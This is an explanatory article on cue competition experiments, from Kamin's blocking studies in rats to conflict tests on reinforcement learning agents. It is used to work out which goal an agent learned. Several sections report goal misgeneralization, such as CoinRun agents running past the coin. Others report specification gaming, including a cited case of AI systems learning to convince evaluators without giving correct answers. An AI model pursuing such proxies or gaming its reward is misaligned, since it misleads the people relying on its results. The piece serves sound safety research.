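# Cue competition experiments for finding out which goal a trained agent learned

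## Why training can leave an agent's goal undecided

In a cue competition experiment, two or more features of a situation, such as a colour and a position, predict the same reward, so a learner can succeed by relying on any one of them. Psychologists call these features cues. The experimenter trains the learner on the cues together or one after another, then tests them separately or against each other and records which cue the learner's choices follow. The designs come from animal research, and AI researchers now use the same or similar ones on neural networks because a network can learn to earn all the available reward without learning what its designers intended.

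In a hypothetical case, a company trains a robot to fetch one box from a room that holds two. The company wants the red box, because red boxes hold medical supplies. The robot earns one point for bringing the red box to the door and nothing for bringing the blue one. The employee who stocks the training rooms happens to put the red box on the left every time. After several thousand rooms, the robot always brings the correct box.

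Its record fits at least three goals: fetch the red box, fetch the box on the left, or fetch a box only if it is both red and on the left. In every training room, all three lead to the same box and earn the same point. Another million rooms from the same employee would not help distinguish the goals, since the same would be true there. The goals lead to different behavior only in rooms that the employee never set up.

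| Room | "Fetch red" | "Fetch left" | "Fetch the red one on the left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red on the left, blue on the right (training) | Red box | Red box | Red box |
| Blue on the left, red on the right | Red box | Blue box | No box qualifies |
| Red on the left, red on the right | Either box | Left box | Left box |

Swapping the boxes separates colour from position. If the robot then stood still, it might have the third goal, or the unfamiliar room might have disrupted its behaviour. The room with two red boxes would help to show which explanation is right.

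The robot is trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts an agent's policy over many attempts so that the agent collects more of a numerical score, the reward. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The training distribution is the set of situations in which the agent practises, together with how often each comes up. Fetching red boxes is the intended goal, the one the designers wanted the agent to pursue. Fetching left-hand boxes is a proxy, an outcome that coincides with the intended goal in training but may not do so later.

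### Goal-environment ambiguity

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls the robot's situation goal-environment ambiguity and defines it formally. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives, U and U′, if exactly the same policies are optimal for both on every distribution that the developers train on. (A policy is optimal for an objective when no other policy has a higher expected score on it.) In the training rooms, the best policies for collecting red boxes are exactly the best policies for collecting left-hand boxes, so the company's environment is ambiguous between the two objectives.

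Friedl and colleagues then prove a lemma about the training objective U and another goal U′. Suppose that under some conditions outside training, every policy that is best for U′ does very poorly on U. Suppose also that the training procedure may output any agent that is fully capable on the training distributions. Then the procedure may output an agent that pursues U′ when conditions change. Because the environment is ambiguous, an agent that skilfully pursues U′ everywhere also behaves optimally for U throughout training, so the procedure may produce it.

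The lemma shows what is possible but not how likely it is. It assumes that training doesn't favor any of the agents that score equally well, but real training procedures do. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which of several equally good solutions emerges depends on the system's inductive biases, meaning the leanings of its architecture and learning algorithm, and on chance, such as the random numbers that set a network's starting weights. A robot of one design might nearly always learn to fetch red boxes, and an experiment could reveal this even though the training record would not.

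A very wide range of goals can fit the same training record. Shah and colleagues give a small example, without a neural network, in which an assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, from two of her past choices. The assistant scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops, and a night term that is 1 if any of the flight is at night and 0 otherwise. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes expense, stops and night flights. On the first occasion she chose a non-stop night flight at a cost of 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. Her weights give the three flights scores of −10, −12 and −13, so the non-stop flight wins. It also wins under the weights 1, −5 and 2, which describe a customer who likes expensive flights at night and give scores of 9, 1 and 3. Alice's choice on the second occasion also scores highest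 under these weights.

Alice took the only non-stop flight both times. A strong enough dislike of stops therefore reproduces her choices whatever the other two weights are, so those choices give almost no information about how she feels about price or night travel. An assistant that happens to learn the second set of weights gets a perfect training score, but Shah and colleagues show that when it is given a new menu of flights, it books the one Alice would like least.

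An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training rewards distinguish that goal from the intended one. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent moved around a grid, gaining a point for each apple and losing one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no points. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were very useful. When they then ran it for 200 steps, it kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Its training had included evidence that apples earned points and shields did not, but a policy that overvalued shields had scored well enough to persist. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to include stretches without monsters, did not make this mistake.

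### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defined it for agents that learn from reward. Such an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. The paper also reported the first experimental demonstrations, including a video-game agent that ran past the coin it was supposed to collect.

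Langosco and colleagues test whether an agent is "acting capably" by comparing two explanations of the path it takes. The first treats the agent as pursuing some reward, and is scored by the probability that a pursuer of that reward would have taken this path, averaged over many candidate rewards. The second treats the agent as a device that follows a fixed rule and has no aim, and is scored by the same kind of average over many such rules. If the first average is higher and the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. They applied the test to policies on a small grid. One policy kept travelling to the square where the goal had been during training, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. The probability was about 0.07 for another policy, which had memorized a single route and moved at random when it started from somewhere else.

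That second policy had lost its skill, which is a different and usually milder failure. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that must visit coloured spheres in a certain order, which it can learn by following an expert partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still moved skilfully around the obstacles, but it followed the partner. It collected so many penalties that it would have scored higher by doing nothing, even though it could observe its past rewards.

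Shah and colleagues' definition is broader than the one by Langosco and colleagues, since it covers any learning system, but stricter in requiring that the system still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little more tuning would get it to perform that task well. A robot with a failed colour sensor that brings the left-hand box would not qualify. Neither definition is fully precise. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and Langosco and colleagues concede that their calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that Langosco and colleagues never define "low reward". This omission hardly matters for a robot that brings the wrong box in nine rooms out of ten, but it does matter for one that errs occasionally.

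Goal misgeneralization also differs from reward misspecification, or specification gaming, in which the problem comes from a badly written reward. If the company had given the robot a point whenever a camera at the door registered something red, the robot might have learned to wave a red cloth, scoring highly on a reward that failed to capture what the company wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a real case in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers. In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the agent scores poorly on the reward that trained it, as Langosco and colleagues point out.

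Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a single system can have both problems. The training record may not show which one is present. If the company had carelessly written its reward for left-hand boxes, the scores in the training rooms would have been unchanged. The two cases differ only in the reward the robot would have received in rooms it never entered.

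### What counts as a learned goal

In these experiments, a learned goal is a short description of what an agent's choices follow across situations. If the robot's choices follow colour when colour and position vary separately, then "fetch red" describes its learned goal. This doesn't mean that the robot experiences or intends anything, which an experiment on choices can't show. Shah and colleagues' definition likewise allows a system to have a goal without representing it internally or wanting to reach it.

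Compactness is what gives the description its value, because a bare list of past choices would predict nothing about the next one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, show how to check for it. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Then they placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. With 24 objects there were 276 pairs to try. They gave every object a single score and modelled the choices by the rule

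probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, so 24 scores could largely replace 276 separate records. Nothing in the agents' training had forced their choices among unfamiliar pairs to fit a single set of scores, and saying that an agent had learned a goal would mean little if its choices did not fit one.

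This working definition is open to dispute. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, observe that there is still no established method for attributing goals to artificial agents. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that a mouse heading for cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. A cue experiment tests something narrower, such as whether an agent goes toward red or goes left when it can't do both, and the result applies only to those two cues.

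### The same problem in classifiers and in rats

Image classifiers do not pursue goals, but their training can also leave open which cue they learn to use. Learning a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding ones is usually called shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a simple network to tell stars from moons in pictures where shape, size and location each gave the answer. The network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places.

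Geirhos and colleagues also report a story from the psychologist Nicholas Rawlins (personal communication) about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour on its walls. This was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to tell the colours apart disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

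The experimenters solved their puzzle by separating two cues that had always appeared together and watching what the animals did. Psychologists have used this idea extensively and found that cues can interfere with each other's learning, in effects called overshadowing and blocking. Whether such experiments can show which cue an artificial agent learned depends partly on whether the question is about one agent or about the training procedure. In the box-fetching example, the company can test what one trained robot prefers by rearranging the boxes in front of it. To learn what the training procedure tends to produce, the company would have to train many robots, varying their random starting weights or the order in which they encounter the cues, and compare the results.

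## How animal experiments separate cues that occur together

Since Ivan Pavlov's experiments on dogs in the early twentieth century, psychologists have studied how animals learn about cues that occur together. Most of this research uses classical conditioning, in which an experimenter repeatedly presents a cue, such as a tone, shortly before an outcome, such as food or a shock. The animal can't change the outcome, but it begins to respond to the cue in anticipation. If a tone and a light always precede the same shock, an animal's response to the pair doesn't show how much it has learned about each cue. To find out, the experimenter presents one cue alone and compares the response with that of animals trained differently.

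### Overshadowing

Overshadowing occurs when an animal learns less about a cue in a compound than it would about the same cue alone. The basic design has two groups.

| Group | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Compound | A and B together, then the outcome | B alone |
| Control | B alone, then the outcome | B alone |

Both groups experience B before the outcome equally often. Without the control group, animals might respond weakly to B only because it is a faint sound, which they learn about slowly with or without other cues. Quigley and Haselgrove (2023), in *Overshadowing, but not relative validity, between the elements of an outcome*, note that presenting cues together sometimes weakens learning about only one of them and sometimes about both. They cite demonstrations in rats, goldfish and humans.

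Pavlov had reported that a weak cue drew no response on its own after training alongside a strong one. Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, pointed out a weakness in this evidence: at least some of Pavlov's dogs had learned about the stronger cue in earlier experiments. Kamin, who worked at McMaster University in Canada, used rats with no such history. The hungry rats first learned to press a bar for food in a dark chamber. Four times in each two-hour session, Kamin then turned on a light, a noise or both for three minutes and followed it with a half-second shock. Rats that expect a shock press less, so Kamin measured learning by a suppression ratio:

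suppression ratio = presses during the cue / (presses during the cue + presses in the three minutes before it)

A rat that presses 20 times before the cue and 20 times during it has a ratio of 0.50, which means the cue has no effect. If it presses 5 times during the cue, the ratio is 0.20, and if it stops pressing, the ratio is 0. Lower ratios therefore indicate more learning.

After 16 trials with the light and an 80-decibel noise together, the ratio was 0.05 for the light and 0.25 for the noise, so the rats had learned about both. Kamin then repeated the experiment with a 50-decibel noise and eight trials. The ratio was 0.03 for the light but 0.42 for the noise, which is close to no effect. When these rats were then trained with the quiet noise alone, they did not learn it significantly faster than rats that had never heard it.

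Overshadowing disappeared when Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamps. The rats then almost stopped pressing the lever during either the light or the noise, even when the noise was only 50 decibels. The relative intensity of the cues therefore can't be the whole explanation. Kamin proposed that one cue overshadows another when rats learn about it sooner. With the mild shock, they learned about the light within five trials, before they had learned much about the quiet noise, whereas with the strong shock they learned about every cue within a few trials.

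### Blocking

In the blocking experiment, Kamin also created such a head start deliberately, by teaching some rats that the noise predicted the shock before the light appeared. For all the groups below, the noise was 80 decibels, the shock was 1 milliamp, and every trial ended in a shock.

| Group | First phase | Second phase | Median ratio for the light alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise first | Noise, 16 trials | Noise and light, 8 trials | 0.45 |
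| Compound only | None | Noise and light, 8 trials | 0.05 |
| Compound first | Noise and light, 8 trials | Noise, 16 trials | 0.25 |
| Noise only | Noise, 24 trials | None | 0.44 |

The compound-only rats show that eight pairings of the light with the shock were normally enough for strong learning. However, they received fewer shocks than the noise-first rats, and the extra shocks could have made a difference. Kamin therefore gave the compound-first rats the same trials as the noise-first rats, in the opposite order. Their test came four days after their last trial with the light, and Kamin found that this delay weakened their response, but they still responded to the light much more than the noise-first rats did. The noise-only rats show how rats respond the first time they see the light. Their ratio was 0.44, almost the same as the 0.45 of the noise-first rats, which had experienced the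 light before a shock eight times.

*"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, by Kamin, reported that blocking also occurred when the light was trained first and the noise was added later. Giving the noise-first rats 24 compound trials instead of eight left the ratio at 0.45, so the earlier noise training had not merely delayed learning about the light. When rats had only four noise trials at the start, the ratio fell to 0.26, which indicates partial blocking.

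Later experimenters often use a different control group, which is trained first with a third cue, C. In the first phase, the blocking group gets A with the outcome and the control group gets C with the outcome. In the second phase, both groups get A and B together with the outcome. In *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016) describe this as the most appropriate of the common controls. Both groups get the same number of outcomes in the same order, and both get a new cue in the second phase. They differ only in whether the cue from the first phase is still present in the second.

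### Relative validity

In blocking and overshadowing, every cue predicts the outcome perfectly. Allan Wagner and colleagues reported a related effect in 1968 with a cue, X, that precedes the outcome only half the time. X always appears with one of two other cues, A or B, and appears with each equally often.

| Group | Trials with A and X | Trials with B and X | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True discrimination | Outcome every time | No outcome | X alone |
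| Pseudo-discrimination | Outcome half the time | Outcome half the time | X alone |

Animals respond less to X after the true discrimination, where A shows exactly when the outcome will come. The control group is needed because a cue followed by the outcome only half the time might produce a weak response anyway. X predicts the outcome equally well in both groups, so the difference must come from what A and B predict. Wagner and colleagues found the effect in rats and rabbits, and Quigley and Haselgrove cite later demonstrations in pigeons and in people's judgements of causes. How much an animal learns about a cue depends on how well other cues predict the outcome, so an experimenter can't work it out just from how often the outcome followed that cue.

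### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that could account for these effects. Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, a paper on software that simulates theories of conditioning, set it out alongside several rivals. For a cue B that is present on a trial, the rule is:

change in V(B) = α(B) × β × (λ − total V)

V(B) is the associative strength of B, or how strongly B predicts the outcome. α(B) is the salience of B, or how noticeable it is, and β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and is zero on trials without the outcome. Total V is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on the trial. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, which measures how surprising the outcome is. Cues compete because this error depends on total V. A cue stops gaining strength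 once all the cues together predict the outcome, even if it contributes very little itself.

Suppose that λ is 1 and that α × β is 0.2 for both A and B. On the first trial with A alone, the error is 1 and A gains 0.2. On the second trial, the error is 0.8 and A gains 0.16. The error shrinks by a fifth on each trial, so after 20 trials A reaches 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 0.99. When B joins A, the remaining error is only about 0.012. The two cues split it equally, so B gains about 0.006 in total, however long the compound training continues. In a control group that starts with the compound, each cue gains 0.2 on the first trial, 0.12 on the second and 0.072 on the third, and B eventually reaches 0.5.

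The rows below use the same settings with Kamin's numbers of trials. In the last row, a stronger shock accompanies the compound, and the calculation assumes that the stronger shock doubles λ.

| Training before eight compound trials | Strength of the light under the rule | Kamin's median ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Noise, 4 trials | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Noise, 16 trials | 0.01 | 0.45 |
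| Noise, 16 trials, then a stronger shock with the compound | 0.51 | 0.14 |

The rule gives strengths and Kamin measured lever presses, so only the order of the groups can be compared, and it agrees well between the two columns. In the last group, Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamps when he added the light. The noise no longer fully predicted the shock, and the rats learned about the light. Rats that had the 4-milliamp shock from the beginning still showed blocking, with a ratio of 0.36, so the last group learned about the light because the shock changed.

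Overshadowing follows from differences in salience. If A is three times as salient as B, with rates of 0.3 and 0.1, it gains three times as much strength on every trial, and the strengths end at 0.75 and 0.25. B alone would eventually have reached 1. With equal saliences, each cue would end at 0.5, so each would overshadow the other. The rule less easily explains Kamin's finding that a strong shock abolishes overshadowing, since a larger β or λ would leave the three-to-one split unchanged. It can explain the result only if a quarter of the larger total is enough to make a rat stop pressing.

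The Rescorla–Wagner model needs an additional assumption to predict the relative validity effect. If β has the same value with and without the outcome, and the cues are equally salient, the associative strength of X settles at about 0.33 in both groups, so the model predicts no effect. If β is twice as large when the outcome occurs, X still ends at 0.33 after the true discrimination but reaches about 0.44 after the pseudo-discrimination. Fixman and colleagues' software lets users set the two values separately for experiments of this kind.

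### Theories based on attention

In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the salience of a cue never changes. Nicholas Mackintosh in 1975, and John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall in 1980, proposed instead that animals learn how much attention to give each cue. In both theories animals learn faster about a cue when they pay it more attention, but the theories give opposite accounts of which cues get attention. Mackintosh proposed that animals attend to the best available predictor of the outcome, so in a blocking experiment they attend to A and learn to ignore B, which adds no information. Pearce and Hall proposed that animals attend to cues whose consequences are still uncertain. Once A reliably predicts the outcome, the compound's consequences are no longer uncertain, so attention to both cues declines.

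Mackintosh's theory predicts that animals will quickly learn new things about a cue that has been a reliable predictor, while Pearce and Hall's predicts that they will learn slowly. Fixman and colleagues report experimental support for both theories and include a hybrid model by Mike Le Pelley that multiplies the two kinds of attention together.

One of Kamin's experiments provides evidence about whether blocked animals stop attending to the new cue. After the usual 16 trials with the noise, one group had eight trials with the noise and light together. A second group had one such trial and then seven with the noise alone, and a third had eight more with the noise alone. Kamin then trained all three groups on the light alone for four trials. The median ratios over those trials were 0.28, 0.28 and 0.38, so the first two groups had learned a little about the light, all of it from the first trial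 with both cues.

An attentional theory can explain why the first trial was different, since a rat must encounter the light before it can learn that the light is redundant. But if the next seven trials had taught the rats to ignore the light, the group given those trials should have learned about it more slowly afterwards, and it didn't. Kamin attributed the difference on the first trial to surprise. In 153 rats, the median ratio rose from 0.02 on the last noise trial to 0.15 when the light first joined the noise, before any shock had followed the compound. The new light seems to have disturbed the rats' expectation of the shock, which would leave some prediction error to learn from.

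### Whether animals fail to learn the weak cue or fail to express it

All these theories assume that the animal learns little about a blocked cue. In Ralph Miller's comparator hypothesis, the cues compete during the test instead. During training, the animal learns that A precedes the shock, that B precedes the shock, and that A and B occur together. When B later appears alone, it also reminds the animal of A. The animal responds strongly to B only if B predicts the shock well compared with A and the surroundings, so if A is a strong predictor, the animal can respond weakly to B even when it has learned well that B precedes the shock.

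This disagreement affects what we should expect a learner to do in new conditions. If an animal has never learned that B predicts the shock, weakening A will not make it fear B. But if it has learned this without showing it, it could start to fear B as soon as A is weakened, with no further experience of B.

An experimenter can test this through extinction, which means presenting A repeatedly without the outcome after compound training until the animal stops responding to it. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, B keeps its strength because it is absent from those trials, whereas the comparator hypothesis predicts that the response to B should grow. Kamin tried extinction and found that B remained blocked. In 1985, however, Louis Matzel, Todd Schachtman and Ralph Miller reported that an overshadowed cue recovered after extinction, and Aaron Blaisdell, Lisa Gunther and Miller reported the same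 for a blocked cue in 1999. Peter Holland found no recovery from either effect in experiments published that year.

Even a reliable recovery would not show that the animal had learned about B before A was extinguished. Linda Van Hamme and Edward Wasserman revised the Rescorla–Wagner rule in 1994 so that when a cue appears without another that used to accompany it, the absent cue's strength can also change, in the opposite direction. If A has a strength of 0.99 and no shock follows, the error is −0.99. With a learning rate of −0.1 for the absent B, B gains about 0.1 on that trial. The animal would then be learning about B for the first time during the extinction of A, but its responses would show the same recovery that the comparator hypothesis predicts.

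Schmidt and De Houwer (2019), in *Cue Competition and Incidental Learning*, asked people to press a key for the colour of a word or shape. Each word or shape came in one particular colour on 80% of the training trials, but the instructions didn't mention this. People responded faster when an item had its usual colour, even if many never noticed the pattern. In the test, each word and shape appeared alone and equally often in every colour, so any remaining advantage came from earlier learning.

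The first experiment, with 139 participants, tested for overshadowing. People who had trained on words alone responded 31 milliseconds faster at the test when a word had its usual colour. The advantage was 36 milliseconds for people who had trained on words inside shapes. For shapes, the advantage was 42 milliseconds after training on shapes alone and 37 milliseconds after training on words inside shapes. Response times favoured no overshadowing by about three to one, but error rates were inconclusive.

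A second experiment, with more than 1,200 participants, tested for blocking by showing words or shapes alone and then both together. Participants who were not told to learn the pairings learned the added cue about as well as the original one, and the evidence from their response times was about six to one against blocking. Schmidt and De Houwer told other participants that the words and shapes might predict the colours and that they should try to learn which did. These participants showed blocking in their error rates, with weaker evidence of it in their response times.

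Schmidt and De Houwer suggest that people learn about blocked and overshadowed cues automatically, but that deliberate reasoning suppresses this knowledge. Someone who knows that a word predicts blue has no good reason to think the shape around it also predicts it. The best support comes from a memory test after the second experiment, in which uninstructed participants named the usual colour correctly on 56% of trials for the cue they had met first and about 51% for the added cue. So the same people showed a small blocking effect when they had to decide on an answer, but none when they responded quickly.

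The comparison between instructed and uninstructed people is less direct because, as Schmidt and De Houwer accept, instructions to learn might change what people attend to during training as well as how they later use what they know. Their results also needn't apply to Kamin's rats, which showed almost no sign of having learned about the blocked light, even when Kamin tested for faster relearning.

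### How reliable the effects are

Maes and colleagues failed to find blocking reliably in 15 experiments on rodents, although textbooks present it as a standard result and researchers have reported it in species from snails to humans. Fourteen of the experiments followed published procedures with some changes. The last was an exact replication of a published experiment, with a large sample, and it failed too. The 15 experiments were all the animal studies of blocking that the senior author had run or supervised since 2004, except for two early ones that had also failed and had incomplete records.

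A complete record is valuable here because journals publish successful experiments more readily than failures, which can make blocking look more dependable, and its effect larger, than it is. Maes and colleagues estimated that they had a more than 90% chance of detecting blocking in their first four experiments, on mice, but they based this on effects in similar published studies. If those effects were inflated, the true chance was lower.

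Fabian Soto replied in 2018 that existing theories could explain most of the failures. When A and B are both sounds or both lights, an animal may treat them as similar, so its response to A carries over to B and hides any blocking. Maes and colleagues acknowledged in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* that 10 of their 15 experiments had used cues from the same sense. Soto's explanation can't cover all the failures, because the four mouse experiments combined lights with tones. Schmidt and De Houwer also point out that other researchers have obtained blocking with two sounds. Maes and colleagues do not deny that blocking is real, but their results show that nobody can yet predict which procedures will produce it.

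Cue competition may depend partly on whether the animal controls its training. In *Agency rescues competition for credit assignment among predictive cues*, Kang, Reverte and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of rats in separate chambers. One rat in each pair could start a trial by poking its nose into a port. The other rat received the same cues and sugar at the same moments, whatever it did. The cues lasted 10 seconds, with scheduled gaps of about 10 seconds. Earlier research had found that such rapid trials weaken cue competition.

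In the blocking task, the rats first learned that sugar followed A but not B. They then also received A with a new cue, X, and B with a new cue, Y, and sugar followed both pairs. The eight rats that started their own trials came to respond less to X than to Y, as expected if A had blocked X. The eight passive rats responded to X and Y about equally.

Another task pitted how often sugar followed each cue against the effect of competition. Sugar followed X on 75% of its trials and Y on only 25%. But A was present every time sugar followed X, and B every time it did not follow Y, so the rats could attribute the sugar to A and its absence to B. Rats with control eventually responded more to Y, while passive rats showed no such preference and, if anything, leaned towards X.

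Passive rats did at least as well as the rats with control in a task in which two cues had one meaning separately and the opposite meaning together, so they were not simply worse learners. Blocking does not always require control, since Kamin's rats could not choose when the noise or light came on. Kamin gave only four trials in two hours, so control may matter mainly when trials follow one another quickly. In simulations with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, Kang and colleagues reproduced much of the difference by giving better-than-expected outcomes more weight in rats with control. These rats would then learn about A faster, and A would block X more effectively. The simulations also implied that rats with control would respond more strongly overall, but the real rats did not.

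### Comparing groups and testing one learner

Blocking and overshadowing are differences between groups with different training. Kamin's ratio of 0.45 is informative because rats without the earlier noise training had a ratio of 0.05. If a single rat kept pressing during the light, blocking might be the reason, but so might poor eyesight. To show that earlier training caused the failure to respond to the light, an experimenter needs several learners with that training and several without it. The result describes how learners tend to turn out after that training.

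An experimenter can run a conflict test on a single learner after training. The experimenter puts cues that used to agree into conflict and records which one the learner follows. In the box-fetching example, the company would do this by swapping the boxes. If the robot then brings the red box in 95 rooms out of 100, colour influences its choices more than position does, but the result doesn't show how the preference arose or whether another robot with the same training would share it. Psychologists have other tests for a trained animal, such as outcome devaluation, in which they make the reward unattractive and see whether the animal still works for it.

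A conflict test can give the same result after very different kinds of learning. Suppose a learner always follows the cue with the greater associative strength, and the Rescorla–Wagner rule holds with the earlier numbers. After blocking, A has a strength of 0.99 and B less than 0.01, while after overshadowing the strengths are 0.75 and 0.25. A third learner, trained on A alone for 30 trials and on B alone for 10, has strengths of about 1.00 and 0.89. All three follow A in a conflict test, although the third has learned B well and its two cues never competed. Schmidt and De Houwer included a control group in their blocking experiment partly because a stronger response to the first cue could simply reflect more training on it.

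A blocking effect also doesn't show which cue the learner will follow, because a partly blocked cue can still end up stronger. Suppose that B is now three times as salient as A, with learning rates of 0.6 for B and 0.2 for A, and that A is first trained alone for one trial. Compound training then brings B's strength to 0.60 and A's to 0.40. Without the earlier training of A, B would have reached 0.75, so B was partly blocked, but a learner that follows the stronger cue still chooses B.

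To find out whether training on colour first blocks learning about position, the company would train one set of robots in rooms where only colour identifies the correct box, and another set in rooms where only a third cue does. Both sets would then train in the usual rooms with the red box on the left. The company would then test both sets in rooms with two boxes of the same colour and compare how often each set went left.

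## Conflict tests on reinforcement learning agents

The first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization were conflict tests. Such a test has four steps:

1. List the cues that coincided with reward in training.
2. Build situations in which those cues call for different choices, and change as little else as possible.
3. Run the agent many times and record which cue it follows or reaches first.
4. Measure separately whether the agent can still do the task at all.

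A test can separate only the cues that the experimenter varies independently. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) trained a real robot arm on two sets of examples, one with a banana and one with a watermelon. Each fruit had its own camera angle, and only one of the two scenes had a yellow tablecloth. In the test, both fruits lay on the table in one of these scenes, and the instruction named the fruit that had never appeared there. If the robot went for the other fruit, the scene had probably overridden the instruction. But the camera angle and the tablecloth still changed together, so the test couldn't show which was responsible.

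The fourth step is necessary because a confused agent also makes choices. An agent that wanders at random will reach each of two objects first about half the time, so it will look as if it has no preference between them. An agent that gets stuck will reach neither, and an experimenter who counts only missed rewards could mistake its loss of skill for a change of goal.

### Coins, cheese and keys

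Langosco and colleagues ran conflict tests in four environments adapted from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels. Their agents were neural networks that received only the game's pixels as input. Each agent normally trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, too many for it to succeed by memorizing a few routes.

| Environment | What coincided in training | Test | Result |
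|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall | Coin in a random place | The agent usually ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze, first version | The cheese was always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | The agent went to the corner |
| Maze, second version | The rewarded object was yellow and was a diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red line | The agent usually went to the gem |
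| Keys and chests | Keys were scarce, with two chests for every key | Two keys for every chest | The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. An agent running right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that ignored the coin would collect it, by treating the coin as invisible. Even agents that had only ever found the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline. The coin may therefore still have influenced them slightly, although position clearly mattered much more.

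Moving the coin did not show whether the agent had learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by giving the agent a wall it could walk through. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and kept going right in every one.

"Move right" describes what this agent did, but not everything its network had learned about reward. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the actor then moved the agent on through it.

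The second maze experiment had no positional cue, because the yellow line appeared in random places during training. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 episodes. This figure excludes mazes where the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

Keys and chests is a less clean conflict test, because an agent needs keys to open chests. Only opening chests earned reward, and when keys were scarce, an agent that collected every key did well. When keys were plentiful, the agent went out of its way for keys it could never use. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

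Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in each environment was consistent across several training runs with different seeds. The behaviour is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run, though a handful of runs is too few to show how often a training procedure produces an unusual agent.

### How many contrary levels training needs

One remedy is to include training levels where the cues disagree. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, agents missed it far less often, and more randomization helped further. They separately counted the agents that died or got stuck in levels with the coin in its usual place.

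The agents' reliance on location was harder to remove in the first maze experiment. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region at the top right and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. When the region is larger than one square, going to the corner no longer guarantees finding the cheese. The agents improved as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

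Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* how a proxy goal can persist despite contrary evidence. They call a level distinguishing if a policy can be optimal there for the proxy but not for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese.

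Suppose scores in each level run from 0 to 1, 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and training stops once a policy's average score is within 0.02 of the best possible. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere is optimal in 99% of levels and can lose at most 1 point in each of the others, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best. Training can therefore stop at this policy, even though it may fail in almost every level once distinguishing levels become common. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that pursues the proxy can meet the stopping criterion if the proportion of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerated shortfall. Like the lemma about ambiguous environments, this result shows what training could produce but does not establish how likely that outcome is.

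Their alternative is to train the agent against the worst case, using levels that an adversary picks for high regret. A policy's regret in a level is the best achievable score there minus the policy's score. An agent that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary should supply more such levels until the agent learns to go to the cheese. If the policy can observe the whole level and its greatest possible regret is within 0.02 of the minimum, its average score will be at most 0.02 below the best possible, whatever mixture of levels it is later run on.

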